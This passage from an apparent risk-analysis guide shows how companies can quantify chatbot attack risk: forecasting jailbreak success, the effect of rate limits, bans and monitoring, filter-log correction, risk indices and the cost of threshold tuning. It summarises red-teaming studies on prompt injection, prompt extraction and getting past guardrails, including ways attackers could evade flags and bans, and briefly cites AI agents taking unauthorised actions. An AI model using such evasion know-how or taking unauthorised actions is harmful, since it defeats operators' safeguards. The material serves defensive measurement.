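The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

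Suppose the most dangerous 1% of test messages each have at least a 0.01% chance of getting a bad reply, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. The values of −ln *p* are 9.2 and 6.9, so looking at messages ten times as rare multiplies the value by 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives:

| How rare the message is | −ln *p* | Chance of a bad reply |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
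| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

A company that tests 1,000 messages can estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. It can then calculate the chance that at least one message gets a bad reply, which is one minus the product of each message's chance of not getting one. When every *p* is the same, this is the any-of-K formula.

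#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether older Claude models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast how likely the most effective message among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to get that information.

The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test messages had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

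Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad reply, made from 1,000 messages, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. These tests used the probability of one specific bad reply, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad reply to any one message were wrong by 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

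The method assumes that test and deployment messages come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. Like a confidence interval, the forecast can fail once a new attack becomes public, even if the line fits well. Recent logs reduce this problem for ordinary users, but they can't show what attackers will try next. The forecast also depends on only ten messages, so it is sensitive to which ones the tester collected.

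The method also produces too many replies for people to judge, since sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages yields 100,000. The retailer could use it for leaked addresses, which software can recognise, but hardly for bad legal advice. An error by a factor of 20 is also too large for setting a budget, though the forecast could still show that a failure nobody saw in testing is likely within months.

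### How many attempts to assume

The right *K* depends on who is attacking and how long they can continue:

| Attacker | Rate to use |
|---|---|
| A customer who tries a trick once out of curiosity | One-shot rate |
| A person who spends an evening typing | Any-of-K, with *K* perhaps 20 to 50, and a conversation test |
| Someone running a script | Any-of-K, with *K* set by the message limit, the number of accounts and the time available |
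| Someone using a wording that others have published | One-shot rate for that wording |
| All users together | Forecast for the expected number of messages |

The numbers for a person typing are guesses, and the retailer should replace them with figures from its own logs.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit reduces *K*, but an attacker can increase it again by taking more time or using more accounts. If each account can send 50 messages a day, an attacker with ten accounts can make 3,500 attempts in a week. With a one-shot success rate of 0.1% for every goal, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 97%. Cutting the limit to ten messages a day reduces the attempts to 700 and the chance to 50%. With a one-shot rate of 1%, the same cut barely helps, because the chance of at least one success in 700 attempts is still more than 99%. Rate limits are therefore most useful when the other guardrails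 already stop almost everything.

#### Account bans

Suppose an attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *p*, triggers a flag with probability *f*, and otherwise fails without a flag. If the company bans an account after *b* flags, and the attacker continues until then, the chance of at least one success is

1 − ( *f* / (*p* + *f*) )^*b*

The formula leaves out attempts that neither succeed nor trigger a flag because they don't affect the result. With *p* = 1% and *f* = 30%, a ban after one flag limits the attacker's chance of success to 3%, and a ban after three limits it to 9%. An attacker with ten accounts and one flag allowed on each has a 28% chance, so bans work much better if new accounts are hard to get. The retailer's attacker has no account, so the retailer would have to require a login or block something easier to change, such as a network address.

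Banning users after one flag would also ban some legitimate customers. If a filter has an independent 0.3% chance of wrongly flagging each legitimate message, a customer who sends 20 messages has a 6% chance of at least one flag. The chance of at least three is about 3 in 100,000.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring limits the time an attacker has. If staff review suspicious activity every day, *K* is roughly the number of messages an attacker can send in a day, and a weekly review allows seven times as many. Some models of annual risk also use the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

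Bans and alerts depend on the filter flagging failed attempts. If the attacker finds a style of wording that the filter almost never flags, *f* is close to zero, the account stays open and only the message limit caps *K*. A test should therefore record, for each technique, which failed attempts the filter flagged, and staff should read some long conversations in which it flagged nothing.

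## Deployment records and risk models

Tests can estimate how often attacks succeed, but the retailer's risk profile also depends on how many attacks occur and how much harm each success causes. Evidence on both has to come from deployment records of real chatbots, starting with the retailer's own.

### What a filter log counts

Many companies' only count of attacks is the input filter's log. The log lists the messages the filter flagged, so it leaves out attacks the filter missed and includes harmless messages flagged by mistake.

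Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 100,000 messages in a month and the filter flags 420. In tests, the filter missed 10% of attacks and blocked 0.3% of legitimate messages. About 300 of the flags should therefore be false alarms, which leaves 120 real attacks. If those are 90% of the total, about 134 attacks arrived. The calculation is the same as the correction for a judge's errors, and it is just as fragile when the thing being counted is rare:

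| False-block rate in real traffic | Expected false alarms | Estimated attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 200 | 245 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 134 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 22 |

Staff can avoid most of this uncertainty by reading all 420 flagged messages, which takes seven hours at a minute each. The miss rate is then the main unknown.

Misses also distort the mix of attacks in the log. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard missed 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of the hidden instructions that only changed a model's behaviour. If 100 of each reached a chatbot, the log would contain 99 jailbreaks and 31 hidden instructions, and a company relying on the log would think jailbreaks were about three times as common.

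Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages would reveal some misses, but it is slow. If staff read 3,000 and find no attacks, up to 0.1% of unflagged messages, or about 100 a month, could still be attacks. Looking for the harm itself may work better. The retailer's software could compare every reply with the customer database and pick out any address that doesn't belong to the logged-in user, whether or not the filter flagged the conversation. That would find actual bypasses, but only in categories where software can recognise them.

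The retailer should also record how many people sent the 120 messages, so it can match the count to a one-shot or an any-of-K rate.

Public data can't fill many of these gaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes AI incident reports as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. Even a good figure for attacks on another company's chatbot would depend on that company's users and filters.

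### Incidents, complaints and advisories

The incident collection in Stanley and Lettie's report for MITRE can help a company find categories it has overlooked. It can't provide a frequency, because nobody knows how many conversations took place without an incident. It probably also overrepresents failures that users can screenshot, compared with data theft that nobody notices.

News reports also contain little information about cost. Air Canada's payment to a misinformed passenger is a known loss, but many incidents are embarrassments with no published figure, and some in the collection could have caused harm but did not.

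#### Complaints on Reddit

Users' complaints cover failures that are more everyday. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025 about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used an LLM to sort the reported problems into the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

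Averaged across the chatbots, 61% of the reported problems concerned validity and reliability, such as wrong or inconsistent answers. Safety made up about 6% of all reports and privacy about 4%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often any problem occurs. People complain about what they notice, and someone whose address has leaked to a stranger may never find out. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that many readers shared.

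The category names can mislead a security team. Claude had an unusually high number of reports under "secure and resilient", but most were about unstable service. Many of the privacy complaints were about companies using chat data for training rather than attackers extracting it.

The sorting also adds some error. On 200 entries that people had labelled, the LLM chose the right NIST category 87% of the time. With 13% of labels wrong, a category with a 4% share could easily be much larger or smaller than it looks.

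#### Security advisories on GitHub

Software developers report a different set of problems. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. GitHub, a site where developers share code, published them between January 2025 and January 2026. The team found them by searching for words such as "llm" and "openai", set aside 35 that affected packages unrelated to language models, and labelled a random 100 of the rest using OWASP's 2025 list. An advisory could have several labels:

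| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Shifat and colleagues say the two zeros may reflect what people report. The zeros don't show that chatbots rarely leak their instructions or give false answers. In Cisco's conversation tests, 41% of attempts at prompt extraction succeeded. An advisory describes a defect in a package that its developers can usually fix with a new version. A leaked system prompt often involves no such defect, and nobody issues an advisory when a chatbot misstates a refund policy.

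The 44 supply chain cases don't measure attack frequency either, because each advisory covers one flaw, regardless of whether or how often attackers have used it. The advisories are more useful to a company for checking whether they mention its own software. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the team collected the data.

### A score from the University of Concepción

With so little data on frequency and harm, some researchers have built scores that need neither. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues, who all work at the University of Concepción in Chile, turn the results of a Garak scan into three scores out of 10, for risks to the organisation, to users and to third parties. The calculation has five steps:

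1. Find the share of attempts that produced a failure in each test, at each level of difficulty.
2. Multiply the share by 1.1 for failures that nobody provoked, 0.77 for simple requests and 0.44 for advanced techniques, then add the results.
3. Take the highest total among related tests, such as all those for misinformation. This is a sub-risk.
4. Multiply the sub-risk by a factor for the industry or the users' age.
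5. Combine the sub-risks for each of the three groups, cap the result at 1 and multiply by 10.

The team tried this on three versions of a chatbot that explained a university's regulations, each built on an older model with about 7 billion parameters. They ran each version with and without an instruction to rely on the retrieved documents, admit ignorance and keep answers short. In this table, the score with the instruction comes first:

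| Model | Organisation | Users | Third parties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| Vicuna | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 2.8 |
| Neural Chat | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.8 |

The team concludes that the instruction generally lowered risk or left it unchanged. For third parties, though, two of the three versions scored slightly higher with the instruction.

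#### How the numbers combine

The formula for the last step appears to be wrong. According to the text, the organisation's risk score depends on the higher of two sub-risks, confidentiality and availability, but the printed formula takes the minimum of the two sub-risks and 1. A chatbot that leaked everything but never went offline would score zero. The formula for users has the same problem, and would give a low score to a chatbot that always answered politely but incorrectly.

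The team probably meant to take the higher sub-risk and then cap it at 1. They ran no availability test, so if they had counted the availability sub-risk as zero and taken the minimum, every organisation score would be zero, but Neural Chat's is 0.1.

The scores for users fit neither version. With its instruction on, the Llama 2 chatbot failed all the simple tests with complex questions and 28% of the advanced ones, which gives 0.77 + 0.28 × 0.44 = 0.89. If these failures count as misinformation, even the lowest age factor, 0.5, makes that sub-risk 4.5 out of 10. The sub-risk for inappropriate language is about 0.8. The published score, 1.5, matches neither sub-risk.

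Readers can't fully check the calculation because the study gives the industry factor only as low, medium or high. The third-party scores suggest a value of about 0.25 for education. The Llama 2 version wrote scam messages in 96% of simple tests and 89% of advanced ones, for a total of 1.13. A factor of about 0.25 converts that total to the published 2.9.

That factor changes how serious the results appear. A score of 2.9 falls in the "low" band, although the study's text calls success rates like these critical. Education has a low factor because its data breaches cost comparatively little and governments' AI policies rarely single it out, neither of which makes a scam message less harmful to its recipient.

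#### Where the weights come from

The weights reflect blame rather than loss. An advanced attack counts for 40% as much as an unprovoked failure because the user shares more of the blame. That might matter in a dispute over liability, but a leaked address does the customer the same harm however the attacker got it. A risk model could instead use difficulty to estimate how many people can carry out an attack. The values 0.77 and 0.44 are also those that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, gives to attacks of low and high complexity.

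The age factors range from 0.5 for users aged 18 to 29 to 1.5 for those under 18 or over 65. The same misinformation results can therefore score three times as high for one audience as for another. The team cites research on how older people share false news and on protecting children, but doesn't derive the threefold difference from measured harm.

The three scores are indices, so a 6 doesn't mean a 60% probability or twice the loss of a 3. A company could still run the same scan before and after a change to see whether a score moves. The team provides a second version of the score for this purpose, which averages the test results instead of taking the worst. But the failure rates behind the scores show what changed, and they don't depend on the weights.

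### The Risk Severity Index

In *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025) propose an index with fewer inputs. They sent adversarial prompts in 24 categories to nine models, counting two versions of DeepSeek V3 separately. Their Risk Severity Index combines each model's refusal rate with its "defect rate", both calculated from the replies.

The index is meant for ranking models, and it avoids having to guess factors for industry and age. But neither of its components includes how often people attack or how much damage a successful attack does. The prompts were also designed to be effective, so the results don't reflect the mix of messages a company would receive.

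The scores behind the ranking may not be directly comparable because the team accessed the models in different ways. It used Claude Opus 4 through an API, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their websites, and several other models as downloads. A website can add its own instructions and filters, so the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores may reflect those additions as well as the models themselves.

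### Attack-defence trees

Neither score shows how an attack moves through a system, which matters when a chatbot is connected to customer accounts and other software. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) maps the routes an attack could take through a healthcare assistant that uses patients' records. The attacker's goal, such as leaking those records, is at the top of a tree, and the steps that lead to it are below, with possible defences attached to them.

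To leak records by prompt injection, an attacker first needs a way to send prompts. They could hijack a user's session, steal an access key or already be a user themselves. They then have to write a prompt that works.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step's exploitability with the CVSS formula, which multiplies four factors: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether another person must do something, such as click a link. They take the values from published software flaws that resemble the step, and choose them by analogy where no such flaw exists.

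Two rules then combine the steps' scores. If the attacker can choose between several steps, the highest score is used, because the attacker will take the easiest step. If the attacker needs all of them, the lowest score is used. In one of their examples, two ways of gaining access score 2.8 and 1.6, and the attack that follows scores 2.1. The attacker needs both access and the attack, so the route's exploitability is 2.1, the lower of 2.8 and 2.1. Adding 3.6 for the impact of the goal gives 5.7 out of 10.

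The tree's rules don't combine difficulty scores the way probabilities combine. If an attack requires two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds only a quarter of the time, but under the tree's rules two equally difficult steps are no harder than one. A second easy route also leaves the score unchanged, although it gives attackers another chance.

Another rule can make a defence look better than it is. The main attack gets the complexity rating shared by most of the ways to gain access, and a tie counts as high. Suppose there are two easy ways in and the company secures one of them. The tie makes the main attack count as high complexity, and the route's score can fall from 2.8 to 1.6, even though the attacker can still use the other way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this rule conservative, but high complexity lowers the score.

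The final number is an index for ranking routes. The trees may be more useful than the numbers because they show which defences work against several routes. If session hijacking leads both to leaked records and to false medical advice, stronger login checks help against both. Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, but these are ranks, so a level 4 defence doesn't necessarily cost twice as much as a level 2. Logging and alerts don't change exploitability under this method, though they can limit the damage.

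### Turning evasion time into expected harm

An expected-harm model has to include the frequency and damage that these indices leave out. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe one for developers who fear that novices could use an AI model to cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

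The model represents guardrails as extra time an attacker needs. Hired attackers try to get the system to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each one gets and how many hours it takes. Account bans would interrupt this test, so the attackers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

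The expected harm in a year is

annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers.

Guardrails slow attackers down. If an attacker would get *r* answers in a certain time without guardrails, the guardrails add the time needed to evade them *r* times. After that delay, the attacker has the same chance of success as they would have had without guardrails, but some attackers give up first.

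Suppose 100 people a year want a chatbot's help with a fraud. Each needs ten answers, and anyone who gets them has a 40% chance of success. Without guardrails, getting the answers takes two hours and 80 people are willing to spend that long, so 32 succeed. If guardrails add eight hours and only 25 people are willing to spend ten hours, 10 succeed.

The developer then subtracts the harm that would happen without the chatbot. If four of the 100 would have succeeded anyway, the chatbot accounts for six successes. (The study's printed formula for this baseline uses the success curve for an unguarded chatbot, which must be a slip, because the definitions include a separate curve for having no chatbot.)

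The model estimates harm per year, such as deaths or financial losses, which a company can compare with a limit. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume a fixed number of attempts a year, for instance, although better guardrails might discourage some people from trying. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing values that err towards overstating the risk.

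The model can also be used to estimate how quickly a company must react. In one simulation, the annual risk crossed the limit three months after a technique that defeated every guardrail became public, so a developer who could respond within a month would be in time. The delay occurs because the attackers in the model need weeks or months to do harm. But the retailer's chatbot can leak an address in a single reply, so a published technique would raise the retailer's risk almost at once. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

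### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Somebody still has to supply the number of attempts and the damage. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, ask experts for these numbers in a structured way. They mainly apply this method to criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, but it could also describe attacks on a chatbot.

One way to model the risk is to divide it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack works, and the damage from a successful attack. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They discuss their answers, and then each expert can revise their own.

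A computer turns the experts' answers into probability distributions, draws one value for each quantity, calculates the year's harm and repeats this many times. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers. Experts may have different views of the attack, so one's high estimate of the number of attackers shouldn't be combined with another's low estimate of the number of attempts. The output is a distribution of expected annual harm, which supports claims such as a 10% chance that it exceeds $1 million.

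That probability summarises the experts' beliefs, and so far there is little evidence on how accurate those beliefs are. In one check, the team sent an expert 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a careful reviewer can catch planted errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and three errors, and it didn't compare any estimate with what later happened.

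The full process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single model, so the team also tried using LLMs in the role of experts. The LLMs' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but it is unclear how to interpret the other group's estimates.

Murray and colleagues list two further problems that would affect a retailer. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the method probably understates risks dominated by a few enormous losses, such as a leak of the whole customer list. The model also omits the likelihood that more people will attack once they hear that attacks work.

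The models differ in how they respond to a change in the world outside the test:

| Method | Output | If attacks double | If the damage from each success doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues | Three indices | No change | No change |
| Akiri and colleagues | Index for ranking models | No change | No change |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Index for ranking routes | No change | Changes only if the impact rating does |
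| Clymer and colleagues | Expected annual harm | Doubles | Doubles |
| Murray and colleagues | Distribution of expected annual harm | Doubles | Doubles |

### Which input dominates the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues expect disagreements about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a loss, to deserve attention before disagreements about probabilities, because quantities have no upper limit while probabilities can't exceed 100%. A rough calculation for the retailer shows how they could be right.

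Suppose the retailer's test gives a bypass rate between 0.8% and 5%, which is the interval for 4 successes in 200 attempts, and its staff give 95% ranges for everything else:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers per year | 50 to 1,000 | 20 | 23% |
| Attempts per attacker | 4 to 40 | 10 | 14% |
| Bypass rate per attempt | 0.8% to 5% | 6 | 9% |
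| Damage per bypass | $50 to $5,000 | 100 | 55% |

The rounded shares assume that the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal. Because multiplying inputs adds their logarithms, each input's share is then proportional to the square of the logarithm of its ratio.

Together, these ranges put the highest estimate of annual harm at about 500 times the lowest. If the retailer ran enough tests to know the bypass rate exactly, the ratio would still be about 390. If it instead narrowed the damage to a tenfold range, the ratio would fall to about 120. In this case, the retailer could reduce its uncertainty more by spending an afternoon with the people who handle complaints and legal claims than by running another thousand test attacks.

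In another category, more testing can be the better investment. If 50 attempts have all failed, the bypass rate could be as high as 5.8% or very close to zero. For a retailer that puts the lowest plausible rate at 0.01%, the highest is nearly 600 times the lowest, and this input accounts for more than half of the uncertainty.

A wide range can also be a sign that a category combines different events. If the $50 to $5,000 range covers both a single address and a page of customer records, separate severity levels would let staff estimate the damage from each much more precisely.

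## Deciding which filters to reconfigure

A risk profile shows which category probably costs a company most. Before changing a filter, the company also needs to estimate how much the change would save, how many customers it would block, and how many tests the company would need to tell whether it worked.

### A worked risk profile

The fictional figures below describe an insurer whose chatbot answers customers' questions about policies and claims. The insurer made 200 independent test attacks in each category, and people checked every reply. The insurer counts each real attack as a single message, so the one-shot rate applies.

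| Category | Bypasses in 200 tests | Bypass rate | Attacks a month | Harm per bypass | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data disclosure | 4 | 2% | 50 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Abusive replies | 30 | 15% | 400 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Unauthorised promises | 10 | 5% | 100 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Fraud texts | 0 | Under 1.5% | 20 | $5,000 | Under about $1,500 |

The expected monthly loss is the bypass rate times the number of attacks a month times the harm per successful attack. For data disclosure, a 2% bypass rate and 50 attacks a month give one expected leak a month, for a loss of $20,000. No test attack got the chatbot to write fraud texts (scam messages), so the table uses the one-sided 95% upper bound on the bypass rate for that category.

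Halving the rate of data disclosure would save $10,000 a month, while eliminating abusive replies would save only $3,000, even though abusive replies have the highest bypass rate and data disclosure ranks third.

Data disclosure ranks first even after allowing for sampling error. Its 95% interval runs from about $7,800 to $50,000 a month, compared with $2,100 to $4,100 for abusive replies and $1,400 to $4,500 for unauthorised promises. The last two intervals overlap, so the order of those categories is uncertain.

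These intervals treat the attack counts and the harm per bypass as exact. The insurer can check how wrong those figures would have to be to change the ranking. With the other figures unchanged, data disclosure stays first unless a leak costs less than $3,000 or fewer than eight people a month try to cause one. If staff are sure that neither is true, they don't need a better estimate to choose the category.

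### Finding the guardrail to change

Several guardrails affect each category, so the insurer still has to find out which one failed. With only four leaks, staff can read them all. If the input filter scored the four messages just below its threshold, a stricter setting would help. If it scored them near zero, a stricter setting probably wouldn't help, and the insurer should look at the search or the output filter instead.

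A company can also switch guardrails on separately and repeat the test. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, did this with four small programs that imitate a chatbot without using a language model. One had no defences and another had only a filter for known attack phrases. A third had only usage limits, including a maximum of five requests a second. The last had all of these, plus a login check on its tools and a filter that removed passwords and personal data. The table counts the responses in which the scanner found a weakness:

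| OWASP category (2025) | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Usage limits appear to prevent disclosure, although they do not recognise sensitive data. According to Maiorano, the scanner sent requests so quickly that the rate limit cut off the disclosure test before it reached the leak. An attacker who waited between messages would presumably get the data. The insurer should therefore check what stopped each attack before crediting a guardrail with stopping it.

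In a chatbot that works in stages, the tester can also measure how far each attack gets. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested a research assistant that summarises sources, revises the summary and writes a report. The team works at Nvidia, which makes the assistant, and Lakera, which sells AI security products. They scored attacks from 0 (failed) to 1 (fully successful).

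Attacks hidden in retrieved documents averaged 0.38 after the first summary but only 0.17 in the final report, so the later stages weakened them. Attacks typed by the user went from 0.42 to 0.44. The team concludes that developers should focus on checking user input and the final report, since the middle stage gives little protection against attacks typed by the user.

### When a stricter threshold is worthwhile

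A stricter threshold is worth adopting if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the extra false blocks:

attacks × drop in bypass rate × harm per bypass > legitimate messages × rise in false-block rate × cost per false block

If the filter covers several categories, the left-hand side is the sum over all of them.

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gets 100,000 legitimate messages a month. A stricter input filter would cut the bypass rate for data disclosure from 2% to 1%, saving $10,000 a month. It would also raise the false-block rate from 0.3% to 0.8%, blocking 500 more legitimate messages. If each of those blocks leads to a call to the call centre that costs $4, the extra calls cost $2,000, leaving a net gain of $8,000 a month.

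This decision would still be right if the estimates were fairly far off. At the bottom of the interval for data disclosure, halving the rate would still save $3,900. The change would be a mistake only if a false block cost more than $20. However, if the new setting halved only abusive replies, it would save $1,500 and cost $2,000, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even though abusive replies have the highest bypass rate.

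The insurer has to measure the drop on the whole chatbot, because a filter's own miss rate can fall without preventing any leaks.

#### Comparing each step

The insurer should compare each setting with the next one, because the later steps usually catch fewer attacks and block more customers:

| Setting | Leaks a month | Legitimate messages blocked | Cost of leaks | Cost of false blocks | Total |
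|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 1.0 | 300 | $20,000 | $1,200 | $21,200 |
| Stricter | 0.5 | 800 | $10,000 | $3,200 | $13,200 |
| Strictest | 0.4 | 2,800 | $8,000 | $11,200 | $19,200 |

The middle setting is best. Moving from it to the strictest setting saves $2,000 a month in leaks but costs $8,000 in false blocks. An insurer that compared only the strictest setting with the current one would still adopt the strictest, because it is better by $2,000 a month.

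Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score instead. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for harmful prompts, uses this method. But F1 doesn't account for the cost of each kind of error. For the insurer, a leak costs 5,000 times as much as a false block, so the threshold with the highest F1 score could easily be too lenient.

#### How much thresholds can do

Lowering a filter's threshold can catch more attacks with few extra false alarms. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compares open-source scanners, including Vigil and LLM Guard. Lowering Vigil's threshold from 0.999 to 0.98 caused only slightly more false alarms, and Vigil then caught about as many attacks as LLM Guard, which flags harmless prompts much more often.

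A threshold that works for one kind of attack may miss another. In the tests of *Reflex-Guard*, two kinds of attack had average scores of 0.79 and 0.63, well above the default threshold of 0.25, but a third averaged 0.05. The developers recommend a threshold of 0.03 for the third kind. None of 2,000 harmless prompts scored that high, but this result is compatible with a false-block rate of up to 0.15%, or 150 of the insurer's messages a month. The insurer's customers may also write quite differently from the people who wrote those prompts.

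For some filters, no setting is good enough, and the company needs another kind of control. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines guardrails that score what influenced an AI agent's action. When the threshold was high enough to allow every legitimate action in the test, the score caught only 12 or 18 of 48 unauthorised actions, depending on which model calculated it.

### Alternatives to a stricter threshold

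The insurer could restrict the chatbot's search to the logged-in customer's own records. If all the leaks came through the search, this would save the full $20,000 a month and block no legitimate questions. If the work cost $60,000, it would pay for itself in three months compared with doing nothing. Compared with the stricter threshold, which already gains $8,000 a month, the restriction would gain a further $12,000 a month and pay for itself in five months. The $20,000 and the $8,000 can't be added together, because restricting the search would leave no leaks for the filter to stop.

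*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a strict version of this for government chatbots. Each session gets a signed token that lists the databases it may query, and nothing the user says can extend the list. Patil's simulation didn't include this part of the design. Restricting access isn't possible for every chatbot, since one that helps staff handle claims may need to reach any customer's records.

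#### A second check

A company can send flagged messages to a slower but more accurate filter instead of blocking them immediately. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) describes a test of this on legal contracts, some of which contained hidden instructions. Anthropic's small Haiku model read every contract, and a larger model rechecked those it flagged. Together they caught 90.0% of the attacks and flagged no harmless contracts. Acting only when Haiku was at least 95% confident, which is equivalent to raising the threshold, caught 84.4% and wrongly flagged 0.53%.

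The second check added only about 0.02 cents per contract to the cost of using Haiku alone. It can't catch attacks that the first filter misses, but it might let the insurer make the first filter stricter, because the second check would clear many of the customers the first wrongly flagged.

#### Flagging and human review

A filter can also flag a message for staff and let it through. In Patil's simulation of 1,436 scenarios, this reduced the false-positive rate from 13.8% to 2.9%, because the rate no longer counted harmless messages that the system flagged without blocking. A flagged attack can still do harm before anyone reads it. Flagging might be adequate for abusive replies that cost $50 each, but not for leaks.

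Ghosh and colleagues recommend that a person approve irreversible actions before the system takes them, but note that this depends on having enough reviewers and giving them good summaries. The insurer might require approval before the chatbot promises a payment. Only five unauthorised promises get through each month, so this would save at most $2,500 a month, which the insurer would have to compare with the cost of reviewing every promise, including the legitimate ones.

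### Why the worst result tends to improve

The more categories a company tests, the more likely it is that one looks bad by chance. Suppose 20 categories all have a true bypass rate of 5%, and each gets 50 tests. Any one category has a 3.8% chance of showing at least 6 bypasses, an observed rate of 12% or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.962^20, or about 54%.

The company would probably change the filter for that category and test it again. Even if the change did nothing, there would be a 96% chance of fewer than 6 successful attacks in the retest, and the success rate would average 5% over many such retests. The report would then attribute the fall from 12% to about 5% to the new filter.

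This selection error also affects companies that compare several versions of a product and keep the one with the best results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call it the winner's curse. The version with the best result was often lucky in the test, so its result overstates how well it will do later. A company that tries ten filter settings and reports the ASR of the best one makes the same mistake.

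Whether to correct the results depends on whether the company wants to choose an option or predict how the chosen option will perform. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that uncorrected results were best for choosing, because they use all the data. Uncorrected results were best for prediction only when the options differed greatly, and cross-fitting did better when the options were similar. Cross-fitting divides the data, picks the winner using one part and estimates its performance from the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates.

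The insurer can therefore use its ordinary results to choose a category, but it shouldn't use the 12% to predict how much a fix will help. Partial pooling would bring that figure closer to the average. The simplest way to find out whether a fix worked is to run the old and new configurations side by side on fresh prompts, which keeps the lucky result that led to the change out of the comparison.

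### How large a retest has to be

With 200 tests before and 200 after, halving the bypass rate for data disclosure would typically reduce the count from 4 to 2. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The number of independent tests needed for each configuration is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates before and after. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If the change has no effect, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time (a two-sided 5% level). If the rates really are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it should detect the difference 80% of the time (80% power).

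| Change in bypass rate | Independent tests before, and again after | Paired prompts, best case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive replies: 15% to 7.5% | 275 | 97 |
| Unauthorised promises: 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 310 |
| Data disclosure: 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 780 |

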